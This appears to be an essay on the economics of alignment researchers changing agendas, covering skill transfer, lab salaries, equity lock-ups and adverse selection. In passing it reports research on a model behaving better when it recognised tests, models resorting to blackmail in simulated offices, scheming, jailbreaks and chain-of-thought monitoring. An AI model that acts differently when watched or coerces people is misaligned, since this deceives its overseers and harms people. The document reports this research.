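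In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died at the peak of their careers. Afterward, the scientists' collaborators published less in the field, while the number of articles by everyone else rose by an average of 8.6 percent (the figure is from the working-paper version). These additional articles drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to be highly cited, and many of the scientists who wrote them were new to the field.

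The deaths made these outsiders more willing to enter but did not change their age or skills. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a living leader. In some fields, intellectual, social and financial barriers kept them out even after a death. How hard it is to change topic therefore depends partly on the people already working on the new one. The fall in collaborators' output also shows that a specialist's skills can lose some of their value without her moving, if the person whose work complemented hers is gone.

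### What it takes to make scientists move

Citations show what happens to scientists who changed fields, but many others consider a change and decide against it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money would persuade them. The US National Institutes of Health restricts some grants to topics it specifies. A scientist whose work is far from the topic has to weigh the money against the change of direction and the number of rivals likely to apply. Whether she applies therefore gives some indication of how much money she would need to make the change.

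The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a shift of one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", would require a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract doesn't give this figure but still concludes that switching costs are large. It adds that these grants may attract more productive scientists, which could more than offset the extra expense.

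The $1 million is research funding, not personal pay. It also applies to scientists who could continue their old work if they declined. A scientist whose program has closed can't do that, and would probably move for much less.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, many of its mathematicians emigrated to the United States. They had specialized in different areas from the Americans, so they increased competition much more in some fields than in others. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), Borjas and Doran found that Americans whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive and were more likely to move to lower-ranked institutions or stop publishing.

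A later paper, *Cognitive Mobility* (2015), showed that American mathematicians moved away from the fields that had received many émigrés. Competition for jobs and attention therefore seems to have mattered more to them than the chance to learn from the new arrivals. The mathematics in those fields was as promising as before, but the Americans left because their own prospects there had worsened. This shows that scientists choose topics partly on the basis of their personal stakes, as well as the merits of the work. The evidence covers only what the mathematicians worked on, so it does not show that they came to think less of the fields they left.

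### Expertise and sunk costs

A researcher who says she should continue with an agenda because she has spent ten years on it may mean that her experience lets her produce more there than anywhere else. That is a sound reason to stay, and the pivot penalty suggests that it often applies. Or she may feel that stopping would waste the ten years. This is the sunk-cost error, because the years are gone whatever she does next and her choice can affect only future results.

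People make the mistake of letting sunk costs affect their decisions. In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) report giving discounts to randomly chosen buyers of theater season tickets. Buyers who paid full price went to more plays in the first half of the season than those who got a discount, although every ticket gave access to the same performances.

The sound reason can keep an expert from using a better method, as Jovanovic and Nyarko (1996) showed in *Learning by Doing and the Choice of Technology*. In their model, every method has a best setting that people learn through use, and output falls when they misjudge it. Expected output on a project is

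q(1 − s − x)

where q is the quality of the method, s is noise that nobody can avoid, and x is the person's remaining uncertainty about the best setting.

Suppose the old method has a quality of 1 and the new one 1.2. An expert's uncertainty about the old method is 0.05 and a novice's is 0.40. Anyone who switches keeps half of that uncertainty and adds 0.20, because the new method is partly unfamiliar to everyone. Switching therefore raises the expert's uncertainty to 0.225 and leaves the novice's at 0.40. Each completed project reduces an uncertainty of x to sx/(s + x), where s is 0.1.

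| | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| First project, old method | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| First project, new method | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Second project, old method both times | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Second project, new method both times | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the first project, the expert does better with the old method and the novice with the new one. If each chooses the method that works better for them on that project, the novice overtakes the expert by the second, 0.98 to 0.87. Jovanovic and Nyarko showed that the expert may then stay with the old method indefinitely and stop improving.

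Over both projects, the expert would produce 1.72 with the old method and 1.81 with the new one, so she should switch if she can count on a second project. She should keep the old method if her contract ends after the first project, or if a weak result would lose her the next grant. Senior scientists may therefore change direction less often because they have fewer years to make up the lost output, even if they learn as quickly as anyone else.

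In the model, everyone knows that the new method is better. Researchers choosing between alignment agendas rarely know this, and an expert who doubts the new agenda has another reason to stay.

The formula does not include the ten years. Someone who had reached the same level of skill in ten months should make the same choice. The researcher can check her reasoning by asking whether her case for staying would be weaker if she had learned the work quickly. If it would, part of her case rests on sunk costs. Her expertise is also a reason only for her to continue. The novice in the example does better with the new method from the first project, so an expert can be right to keep using the old method but wrong to train new staff in it.

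## How well skills transfer between alignment agendas

Evidence on how alignment researchers fare when they change agendas comes mainly from job advertisements, interviews with employers and accounts by people who moved. Advertisements list the skills a newcomer needs, which may differ from those an employee could use elsewhere after five years. But comparing advertisements shows which tasks different agendas share. This overlap is relevant because German workers who moved between jobs with similar tasks lost less pay than those who moved to less similar jobs.

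### Five kinds of alignment work

Interpretability engineers run experiments on the inner workings of trained models and build the software for those experiments. Anthropic expects its interpretability engineers to try ideas quickly on toy models and then at scale on large ones, and looks for at least five to ten years of experience building software. Another version of the job, *Research Engineer, Interpretability*, includes extracting activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, and applying steering vectors, which shift those numbers to change the model's behavior. Few employers outside interpretability need these two tasks, but much of the rest of the job is ordinary large-scale engineering, such as finding why a program runs slowly. Google DeepMind told applicants for an applied interpretability job to expect to spend about half their time on new research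 and half on implementing existing methods. Specialists can also work at Goodfire, a company whose team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Evaluators test what models can do and whether they misbehave, while red-teamers try to break their safeguards. An Anthropic alignment job listing includes some of this work, namely writing scripts and prompts that produce test questions and building tools to measure how well new jailbreaks get around a model's safeguards. Evaluators can work for companies, nonprofits or governments. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes evaluation campaigns with frontier labs, research on scheming (models secretly pursuing their own goals) and a product that monitors coding agents. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes work on red-teaming and the science of evaluations.

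Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise models whose work people cannot easily check. At Anthropic, they may test a safety technique by training a model to subvert it, or run debate experiments, in which models argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The team described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science* trains models to follow a user's intent and report their own limitations honestly. The entry requirements for such work are mostly general. Anthropic asks for significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years in software or machine learning and lists safety research only as a preference.

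Learning theorists study how training determines what a model learns. Timaeus, a nonprofit, applies singular learning theory, which uses geometry and statistics to analyze models such as neural networks. In spring 2026 it was looking for experimentalists to scale up its methods, theorists to prove theorems and statisticians to improve its sampling algorithms. Everyone hired would keep detailed research logs, meet weekly and write up results. Applicants did not need deep knowledge of singular learning theory, and existing staff had come from fields including algebraic geometry, information theory and statistical physics.

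Agent foundations researchers try to work out the right definitions before anyone can run an experiment or prove much. Gillen's *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* lists current projects on what concepts are, trust and legitimacy, and better foundations for game theory. The team continues the tradition of an earlier group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

In the table, E marks entries that rest on evidence from employers and J marks those that rest on judgment.

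| Kind of work | A typical week | General skills | Skills tied to the agenda | Who hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability engineering | Experiments on model internals, building tools (E) | Software and machine-learning engineering (E) | Refining one method of breaking a model into parts (J) | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire (E) |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Writing tests, attacking safeguards (E); analyzing transcripts (J) | Programming, experimental design, computer security (J) | Knowing how one kind of misbehavior shows up in tests (J) | Apollo Research, UK AISI, frontier labs (E); security companies (J) |
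| Oversight and training experiments | Training models, testing safety techniques (E) | Machine-learning engineering (E) | Details of one oversight method, such as debate (J) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (E); other companies that train models (J) |
| Learning theory | Proofs, sampling experiments, write-ups (E) | Mathematics, statistics, some programming (E) | One theory's results and open problems (J) | Timaeus, Resolution (E); universities (J) |
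| Agent foundations | Exploring definitions, proving results, discussion (J) | Proof and careful argument (J) | The field's own concepts and sense of what is unsolved (J) | Resolution (E); very few others (J) |

Every entry for agenda-specific skills is a judgment, because employers seldom write down the skills their staff learn that no other employer would pay for. The evidence for general skills is better, because employers have to name those when they recruit.

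### What employers look for

MATS, a program that pairs new alignment researchers with experienced mentors, has twice asked employers what kinds of people they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 researchers, leaders, funders and policy experts for MATS and sorted researchers into three types. Iterators are strong experimenters who test ideas quickly and learn from the results. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new approaches. Amplifiers know enough to do research but are most useful for managing people and projects or explaining the work.

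Safety teams at frontier labs most wanted Iterators, then Amplifiers. Technical organizations with fewer than 10 staff also wanted Iterators most, then machine-learning engineers, but those with 10 to 30 staff most wanted Amplifiers. Funders of independent researchers preferred Iterators to Connectors because they wanted more work on existing directions and fewer speculative new agendas. Academics also mainly wanted Iterators, though they rated Connectors higher than the labs or small organizations did.

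Small organizations had little use for more Connectors because most had formed around the ideas of one Connector, their founder. A very able researcher who has spent years developing different ideas may still be a poor fit. As yams and colleagues note, even a well-known Connector can contribute only as far as an organization's leaders accept her ideas. An Iterator, by contrast, can run experiments for a founder she only partly agrees with. This suggests that a researcher's type of role matters as much as her agenda. For example, a project manager in agent foundations might find a new job more easily than a leading interpretability theorist.

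According to the interviews, organizations often hired Amplifiers with little background in AI safety. Iterators from other fields could need six months or more of training before they became useful. Hiring Connectors from outside was nearly impossible, because people learn to reason about AI safety mainly by spending a long time doing it.

MATS conducted another 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025. Technical employers still mostly wanted people who could execute experiments on an established agenda. They had plenty of promising junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them, so they looked for people who could already work alone. They gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, and less to credentials, interviews and even publications. Frontier labs often chose their own engineers, who already knew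 the company's systems, for jobs putting safety methods into production.

Both reports summarize impressions from interviews with organizations MATS chose. They do not count vacancies or hires, so the rankings cannot show how many jobs exist for each type. MATS also trains people for these employers and may hear most from those that hire its graduates. The preference for experimenters is more credible because it appears in both rounds, but it applies only among people willing to work on the employer's agenda.

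### Tools and beliefs

Code and experimental habits can move between agendas more easily than a person's view of which questions matter. The best-documented example is Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks almost completely. During 2025, it turned to a wider range of safety problems and began to measure its progress on concrete test tasks. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, its researchers' skills, tools and tastes transferred well. They still knew how to manipulate a model's internals, investigate puzzling behavior in depth and design experiments to separate competing explanations.

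The change made expertise in sparse autoencoders less valuable. The team had spent much of 2024 on these tools, which try to break a model's activity into recognizable concepts. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda recalled learning little in the first half of that year, when the team was mainly improving the tools' technical scores. When the team tried them on practical tasks, it found that they were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but that simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

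Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in a set of tests, partly because it recognized that they were tests. When researchers at the company subtracted a steering vector that represented this awareness, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8 percent. The best vector came from comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. General skill in working with model internals was still useful for this project, but years spent refining autoencoders gave no advantage.

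The team itself reported that its skills transferred well, in an article urging other researchers to follow its example, so the claim may be too favorable. Its members also kept their employer, their colleagues and their access to models. Someone who had to find a new job would have found the same change harder.

Other interpretability researchers use the same tools as the DeepMind team but disagree with its choice of questions. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that work judged by its effect on a metric will crowd out work that produces understanding, and agarriga's blog post *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the turn away from autoencoders an overcorrection. A critic could join the DeepMind team and contribute code from the first week, but might spend months on problems she thought unimportant. That would make the job worth less to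 her even at the same pay.

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (2024) describes committing fully to sparse autoencoders and then losing confidence when they revealed less than expected. He had spent six months on the research and already had a place to study model behavior with another mentor, so he had little to lose by admitting doubt. Nanda's team had invested far more and reached a similar conclusion, but it too could use its skills elsewhere. We can't tell from either case how specialists without such an alternative would have judged the same evidence.

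Lee Sharkey changed employers and methods but stayed with interpretability. He worked on sparse autoencoders at Conjecture, co-founded Apollo Research and then joined Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*. His team there has developed ways to split up a network's parameters, the numbers set by training. A career like this requires several employers interested in the same question.

Researchers can also keep their beliefs when they join an organization that does not fully share them. Gillen's team joined Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to automate much of its research, partly to find out whether AI could speed up the team's own work. Gillen wrote that delaying superintelligence was generally a higher priority than technical safety research, and that joining was not an endorsement of everything Resolution did. Resolution lets its research directors choose their own directions and hire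 their own staff, which makes such disagreement easier to tolerate. The team would probably have had to compromise more at a small institute with one agenda.

### Engineering compared with mathematics

The engineering skills that alignment agendas require at entry are portable, because companies far from alignment hire people who can train models and run large experiments. The mathematical skills are general too. Timaeus hired people trained in pure mathematics and physics, and they could presumably return to those fields or move into finance or software. But those employers would not pay for most of what the mathematicians had learned about alignment.

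Losing the market value of specialized skills need not make leaving expensive. A mathematician who spends four years on an alignment theory may find that universities give her little credit for it, since much of the work appears outside journals. But if her earlier training still gets her a job at similar pay, her exit cost is low. An engineer whose skills mostly transfer might lose more by leaving if her current employer pays unusually well.

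Outside jobs that use advanced mathematics may also require engineering. One formal-verification company, which checks software using mathematical proof, wants people who know proof tools such as Lean and Isabelle. In its job listing, *Member of Technical Staff*, the company counts experience running large production systems as an advantage and admits that this profile is unusual. Alignment theorists who have learned Lean have some of these skills, but those who have only written proofs on paper would have more to learn.

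Theorists' prospects within alignment improved in 2026. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team had launched a nonprofit called Sequent, which was renamed Resolution two weeks later (co-founder Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to pursue several theoretical and experimental agendas at once, so that partial success in one can fill a gap in another. For example, it might use learning theory to find out when to intervene in training, and oversight research to decide what behavior to train for.

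Resolution added many jobs, but it expanded theorists' choice of independent employers less than its size suggests, because its founders came from two organizations that already hired theorists. It also depends at first on one funder, the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Coefficient Giving has promised $108 million and will add $52 million if hiring and computing needs justify it. It has also funded Timaeus, so if it lost interest in theory, that could affect both organizations.

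Another employer, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), stopped hiring theorists in January 2024, according to an update to its *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*. Its founder, Paul Christiano, returned to lead it in 2026 and expected it to grow rapidly. ARC tries to explain neural networks' behavior mathematically and to use the explanations to predict how the networks will behave in new situations. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives the work about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes the researchers' labor obsolete. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months.

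ARC tells its staff more plainly than most employers do that its agenda may not last, which gives its researchers a reason to keep their other skills current. They may be able to do so at ARC, because MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* lists experimental and philosophical projects there as well as theoretical ones. Christiano took a doctorate in statistical learning theory and ran the language-model alignment team at OpenAI before returning to ARC. His career shows that a theorist can lead experimental work, but he is too prominent to be a fair guide to what others could do.

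Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, depending on level, for work in Berkeley. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing gives the same in-person figures for Resolution's engineers at each level. A philosopher would probably lose more by leaving than an engineer on the same pay, because the engineer could apply to a frontier lab, while the philosopher's most likely alternative is a university, and Resolution describes its pay as well above academic norms.

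As recently as January 2026, Timaeus was offering contracts at $50 to $100 an hour, tied to grants of six months to a year. A theorist on such a contract had little pay to lose if the agenda ended. A theorist with the same skills who now earns several hundred thousand dollars at Resolution has much more to lose. But Resolution also gives theorists who work elsewhere a new outside option, which lowers their exit cost.

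### What AI does to the value of research skills

AI now does much of the routine work in engineering and mathematics. When Resolution launched, its founders pointed to coding agents that could run experiments and to AI's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. By spring 2026, AI assistants at Timaeus were doing theoretical calculations, writing code and running experiments. Timaeus said its main bottleneck was checking and supervising this work, which it compared to supervising graduate students. It therefore favored applicants who had supervised students, managed research or shown skill with AI assistants.

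AI could make it easier to change agendas by supplying skills that a specialist lacks. The theorist in the earlier skill-weights example had 2 units of engineering and 8 of mathematics, and her output fell by 3.6 when she moved from the institute to the applied lab. If AI tools add 4 units of engineering, her output is 7.6 at the institute and 6.4 at the lab, so she loses only 1.2 by moving. But if they also add 4 units of mathematics, her loss returns to 3.6. The tools reduce her loss from moving only if they add more to her engineering than to her mathematics.

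This assumes that employers still pay as much for each unit of engineering. If everyone can get the same 4 units from AI, the price of those units will fall, and employers will care more about what a person adds. That could hurt an experimenter whose main strength is writing code quickly. It could also make specialists more dependent on their knowledge of one agenda, if they need that knowledge to notice errors in an AI's proof or experiment.

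The employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They found that senior engineers got more from AI tools because they noticed and corrected badly designed code, while junior engineers often accepted it and produced work that someone had to rewrite. The skills they expected to keep or gain value were research taste (the ability to choose promising problems and drop weak ones), strategic judgment, working with people and directing AI systems. Most of the technical organizations also expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, although few had wanted to hire them in 2024.

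These forecasts are uncertain. Interviewees in the 2024 study disagreed about future needs, and when a reader asked how accurate that report had proved, MATS replied that it had not formally checked. Research taste may also become less scarce. In June 2026, Resolution's founders believed that the best human researchers still had much more of it than AI did, but they planned to collect data to help models acquire it.

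Research taste is also hard to demonstrate to a stranger. A programmer can take a test, but a researcher's record of choosing good problems is clearest to the colleagues who watched her do it. Alignment employers rely heavily on endorsements from people they know, so even if her judgment would be useful in many agendas, she might get offers only where someone trusted can vouch for it. Working with people from other agendas could therefore make it easier for her to leave her job, even if it taught her nothing new.

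## Frontier-lab jobs as an alternative for empirical researchers

An empirical researcher who leaves a small alignment organization can apply for a safety job at a frontier lab, which wants many of the same skills and may pay her twice as much. If she can get such a job, she stands to lose little money when her current agenda ends, even if nobody else pursues it. But the labs have few of these jobs and high hiring standards, so many researchers who want one can't get one.

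### What safety jobs pay

In March 2026, Anthropic advertised a salary of $350,000 to $500,000 for the job of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*. It had offered $315,000 to $340,000 in an earlier listing for the same job, so the top of the range had risen by nearly half. OpenAI advertised two similar jobs. The *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* would study whether a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, reveals misbehavior, and the *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* would develop safeguards against extreme risks.

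| Job | Salary | Experience the employer wants |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | $350,000–$500,000 | Significant engineering, some empirical AI research |
| OpenAI, chain-of-thought monitoring | $250,000–$445,000 | Hands-on work with large models |
| OpenAI, frontier risk | $295,000–$445,000 | Two years in AI safety, four in research engineering |
| Google DeepMind, AGI safety (US) | $174,000–$253,000 | Three years in software or machine learning |

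All four jobs also come with equity (shares in the company, or rights to them), and Google DeepMind adds a target bonus of 15 percent, so total pay can be much higher than the salary. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, MATS co-executive director Ryan Kidd said that safety staff at frontier labs earn the same as their colleagues. He guessed that those at mid-level and above make more than $1 million a year, but he had no private data.

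How much more a researcher would earn at a lab depends on where she works now. Kidd believed that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, paid more than $300,000 for most roles, while research scientists at FAR.AI, another nonprofit, earned about $170,000 or less. At Timaeus's hourly rates, a contractor working full-time would make $100,000 to $200,000 a year and could easily double that at Anthropic. Someone at Resolution, where salaries start at $236,000, might not earn much more at Google DeepMind.

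### Why a few researchers earn far more

Meta allegedly offered packages worth $100 million to attract top researchers from OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026). The paper's ballpark estimates of annual pay are about $50,000 for postdocs, around $1 million for most frontier-lab researchers, and more than $30 million for superstars at those labs. Professors fall somewhere between postdocs and superstars. The estimates are based on academic surveys, Levels.fyi pay data for OpenAI researchers, and news reports about the superstars.

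These gaps in pay don't require equally large gaps in ability. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect" that arises when one person's work can reach a very large market and employers can't replace one excellent person with several good ones. At the 2012 Olympics, Usain Bolt won the 100 meters by 0.12 seconds and got far more attention than the runner-up. Plumbers serve one client at a time, so a slightly better plumber cannot earn a hundred times as much as the others.

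AI research meets both conditions. A single improvement to a model can reach almost a billion ChatGPT users, and limited computing power restricts how many large experiments a lab can run. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run ten experiments at once. A very good researcher gets insights from two of them and a superstar from three. Hiring a second very good researcher adds little, because she finds the same two insights. If each insight were worth $10 million, the superstar would be worth $10 million more to the lab than the very good researcher, and labs competing for her might pay her most of that difference.

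The effect would be weaker if there were many superstars, since each additional one would add less. It may also be weaker in safety research, since a better way to supervise models might not increase a lab's revenue as directly as a better way to train them. The estimates do not separate safety research from other work.

Labs have other reasons to pay top researchers well. Many manage teams, and some know the results of expensive experiments that competitors have not run. An experimenter at a small nonprofit has no such knowledge, so the offers labs make to each other's staff are a poor guide to what she could get. The superstar effect could still produce large differences within her team. If labs think that one of two similar colleagues is slightly better at choosing experiments, that person may have a much better outside option. An organization that estimates its staff's exit costs from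 average lab pay will then get the estimate wrong for both colleagues.

### Who can get a lab job

The labs' safety teams are small. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people. This is a columnist's rough estimate, and the total depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work. The teams are also changing quickly. Kidd said in January that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year.

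People the labs reject have few similar employers to turn to. Kidd put the whole AI safety field at 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff and contrasted it with large technology companies, where someone rejected by one can apply to several others. He thought many rejected applicants would do best to start a doctorate in computer science or take an ordinary technology job. Such a job may still pay an experienced engineer well, so her exit cost can be low even if no lab hires her.

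Hiring managers told MATS that they had money and a clear need for staff but could not find enough people who met their standards. The labs are also short of supervisors. Kidd believed that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. Managers therefore look for people who can soon lead projects themselves, and OpenAI likewise asks for "high independence" in its chain-of-thought listing.

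Fellowships give some idea of how many applicants reach lab jobs. Anthropic runs a four-month program in which fellows do safety research with a company mentor. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and over 35 percent of those in past cohorts went on to full-time safety work at Anthropic. Kidd recalled that the program accepted about 2 percent of applicants. If both figures applied to the same cohort, fewer than one applicant in 100 would have gotten a job there this way. Established researchers presumably have better odds than the typical applicant, but the lab still has a large pool to choose from.

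MATS's graduates have gone to a wider range of employers. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 researchers have taken part in the program since late 2021 and that 75 percent of alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits and university groups. When the program had 446 alumni, MATS put that share at about 80 percent and said that around 10 percent had co-founded AI safety startups.

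Neither count shows how many graduates joined labs. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, and the 123 who chose to respond were probably more successful than average. The results place all the respondents from one cohort at frontier labs and 94 percent of the same respondents at AI safety organizations. These categories must overlap or contain errors, so we cannot use them to estimate what share of graduates have this outside option.

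Location rules out some qualified researchers. Anthropic prefers candidates for its alignment science job to live in the San Francisco Bay Area and expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office. OpenAI requires three days a week in San Francisco for the chain-of-thought job, though it helps with relocation. A researcher with a family in another city may decide that the higher salary doesn't justify moving.

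A researcher who joins a frontier lab may also have to give up her own research direction. Anthropic tells applicants that it works as one team on a few large projects, and OpenAI wants people who are not committed to a single method. This suits an experimenter who cares more about reducing risk than about which approach succeeds, but it is less attractive to someone who wants to leave her employer and continue its agenda.

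Some researchers object to frontier labs because these companies build the systems they worry about. A safety specialist who joins one may also end up helping to build them. In a 2024 survey by MATS, two alumni said they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, although one of them also did alignment work. This objection makes a lab job worth less to a researcher, and if it is strong enough, she would lose a lot by leaving her present job, however many labs would hire her.

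### What makes a lab hard to leave

People who join a lab may find it expensive to leave, even if all their skills are general. One reason is equity that vests, which means employees own it only after working for a set time. Suppose a researcher receives shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. If she quits after one year, she gives up $900,000 worth.

That figure overstates her exit cost, because the shares are pay for work she has not yet done, and her next employer will pay her too. If a similar lab would also give her $300,000 in shares each year, she loses nothing by moving. But if her current employer's share price has doubled, she receives $600,000 a year by staying, while a new employer would still offer $300,000. The extra $300,000 is a rent unrelated to her skills. If the price had halved instead, she would receive only $150,000 a year by staying and would have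 a reason to leave.

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026. They opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed that Friday at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). An employee's exit cost could therefore change a lot within a week, even if her skills and her opinion of the research stayed the same.

Company insiders still held billions of shares under a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a public offering. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that Anthropic was considering longer lock-ups than usual and planned to let existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering. The company had separately considered making ordinary employees sell through trading plans arranged in advance, according to The Standard's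 *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. The amended filing of November 10 listed the earliest dates on which holders might sell more of their restricted shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). American securities law also lets holders sell restricted shares to the public only if the shares are registered or qualify for an exemption, as Cooley's *Shares Eligible for Future Sale* explains in model wording for a prospectus.

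A lock-up stops employees from selling their shares, but they can still resign and normally keep the shares that have already vested, although some companies' exit agreements have let them do so only if they don't criticize the company. The lock-up matters mostly to people who need cash to leave. A researcher who hopes to live on her shares while she works independently or joins a nonprofit has to wait until she can sell, and the price may fall in the meantime. Shares in the chip maker Cerebras dropped sharply in the six months after its offering, which hurt employees who had held on to them, according to The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Once lock-ups end, staff with valuable shares will be able to afford work that pays much less, so a public offering could eventually make it easier for them to leave.

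Non-compete clauses, which bar former staff from working for a rival for a time, are harder to assess. The forecasting site FutureSearch cites periods of 6 to 12 months as one reason new AI labs will struggle to expand quickly, but a forecast is weak evidence of what researchers' contracts contain. California law makes nearly all such clauses void, which protects most people in the San Francisco jobs described above. British courts may enforce reasonable ones, so researchers in London could be more exposed. Even on full pay, a year away from rival labs sets researchers back in a field that changes this fast. A long notice period has a similar effect because it delays the next job. Neither necessarily prevents someone from joining a nonprofit or a university, unless the contract defines competitors very broadly.

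A researcher who leaves also loses access to the lab's unreleased models and computing power. OpenAI's chain-of-thought team uses its monitors on the company's largest training runs and tests how changes in training affect a model's reasoning. Nobody outside a frontier lab can do quite the same work. Someone who has built her research around this work would lose part of her agenda by leaving, although other labs could use her skills.

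Much other safety research doesn't need this access. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 fellows program that fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces. Over 65 percent of its fellows have published work from their fellowship. One group tested 16 leading models from several companies and found that they sometimes resorted to blackmail in simulated offices. Fellows get about $15,000 a month for computing, which an independent researcher might struggle to pay for, but MATS budgeted $12,000 per fellow for its whole program, and Kidd said most people spent far less. Access is therefore a much stronger reason to work at a frontier lab for people who study how frontier models are trained than for many who study how finished models behave.

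### How lab offers affect a small organization

Lab offers can make a small organization's staff both more willing to accept redirection and more likely to leave when it happens. Suppose an institute pays an experimenter and a theorist $170,000 each. The experimenter could earn $400,000 at a lab, but she values the institute's mission and independence at $250,000 a year more than anything comparable there. The theorist's best alternative is a university job that pays $110,000 and that he would like just as much, apart from the salary. Moving would cost either of them $20,000.

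| In thousands of dollars | Experimenter | Theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Present job, including its extra value | 420 | 170 |
| Outside option, after the cost of moving | 380 | 90 |
| Exit cost | 40 | 80 |
| Exit cost if the work becomes worth 60 less | −20 | 20 |

The experimenter would lose less if the agenda ended, so she has a weaker financial reason to defend it. But if the institute adopts an agenda that makes the work worth $60,000 less to each of them, she leaves and he stays. If the new agenda is experimental, the institute loses the person best able to carry it out. A raise of a little over $20,000 would have kept her, far less than the $230,000 needed to match the lab. She would have stayed without a raise if she had liked the new agenda as much as the old one.

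Evidence for the first effect is indirect. In an experiment by Jäger and colleagues, workers who came to expect better pay elsewhere became more likely to say they would quit, but the experiment did not test whether they would accept a change in their work. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose members had good job alternatives, changed direction, but its own results might have led it to do so anyway.

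The second effect has somewhat better support. Researchers do move from smaller groups to labs. Johannes Treutlein, for example, began a doctorate at an AI safety research center at Berkeley and has worked at Anthropic since 2024. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* found that the organizations, each with fewer than 50 staff, could not match pay at large technology companies. The organizations most needed people who could lead work on their own, which labs also look for. They tried to hire people whose motivation went beyond pay, and such people may be willing to refuse a lab's offer.

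Lab salaries have not stopped nonprofits from growing. Kidd said that FAR.AI was doubling each year despite paying much less than the labs. The supply of newcomers is growing too. Applications to MATS rose by 40 to 70 percent a year, while the field as a whole grew by about 25 percent. But newcomers can more easily replace a junior experimenter than a senior one. A small organization that loses its only experienced experimenter may have to postpone a new research agenda even if it has money and plenty of applicants.

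## Informal publishing and the route into academia

Employers pay for a skill only if they can tell that a person has it. Alignment organizations often find out from colleagues they trust. A university department or a company outside the field may know nobody who has worked with the applicant, so it relies more on the applicant's written work. A researcher who has written only forum posts or internal memos may have little to show such employers.

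### When only the employer knows

Greenwald (1986) argued in *Adverse Selection in the Labour Market* that employers' better knowledge of their own staff can seriously limit a worker's freedom to change jobs. Employers know which of their staff are best and try hardest to keep them. If they succeed, the people who change jobs are less able on average than those who stay, so other employers offer less to anyone who applies.

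Suppose half of an institute's researchers would do work worth 150 at any employer and the other half would do work worth 90, but only the institute knows which are which. If everyone were equally likely to leave, outsiders would offer the average, 120. But if 10 percent of the stronger researchers and 30 percent of the weaker ones leave each year, only a quarter of those who leave are strong, and the average offer falls to 105. The institute can then keep a strong researcher by paying her slightly more than 105 for work worth 150, even though her skill is completely general. If the institute closed and everyone left at once, offers would rise to 120, as long as outsiders knew that the closure was why she was looking for a job.

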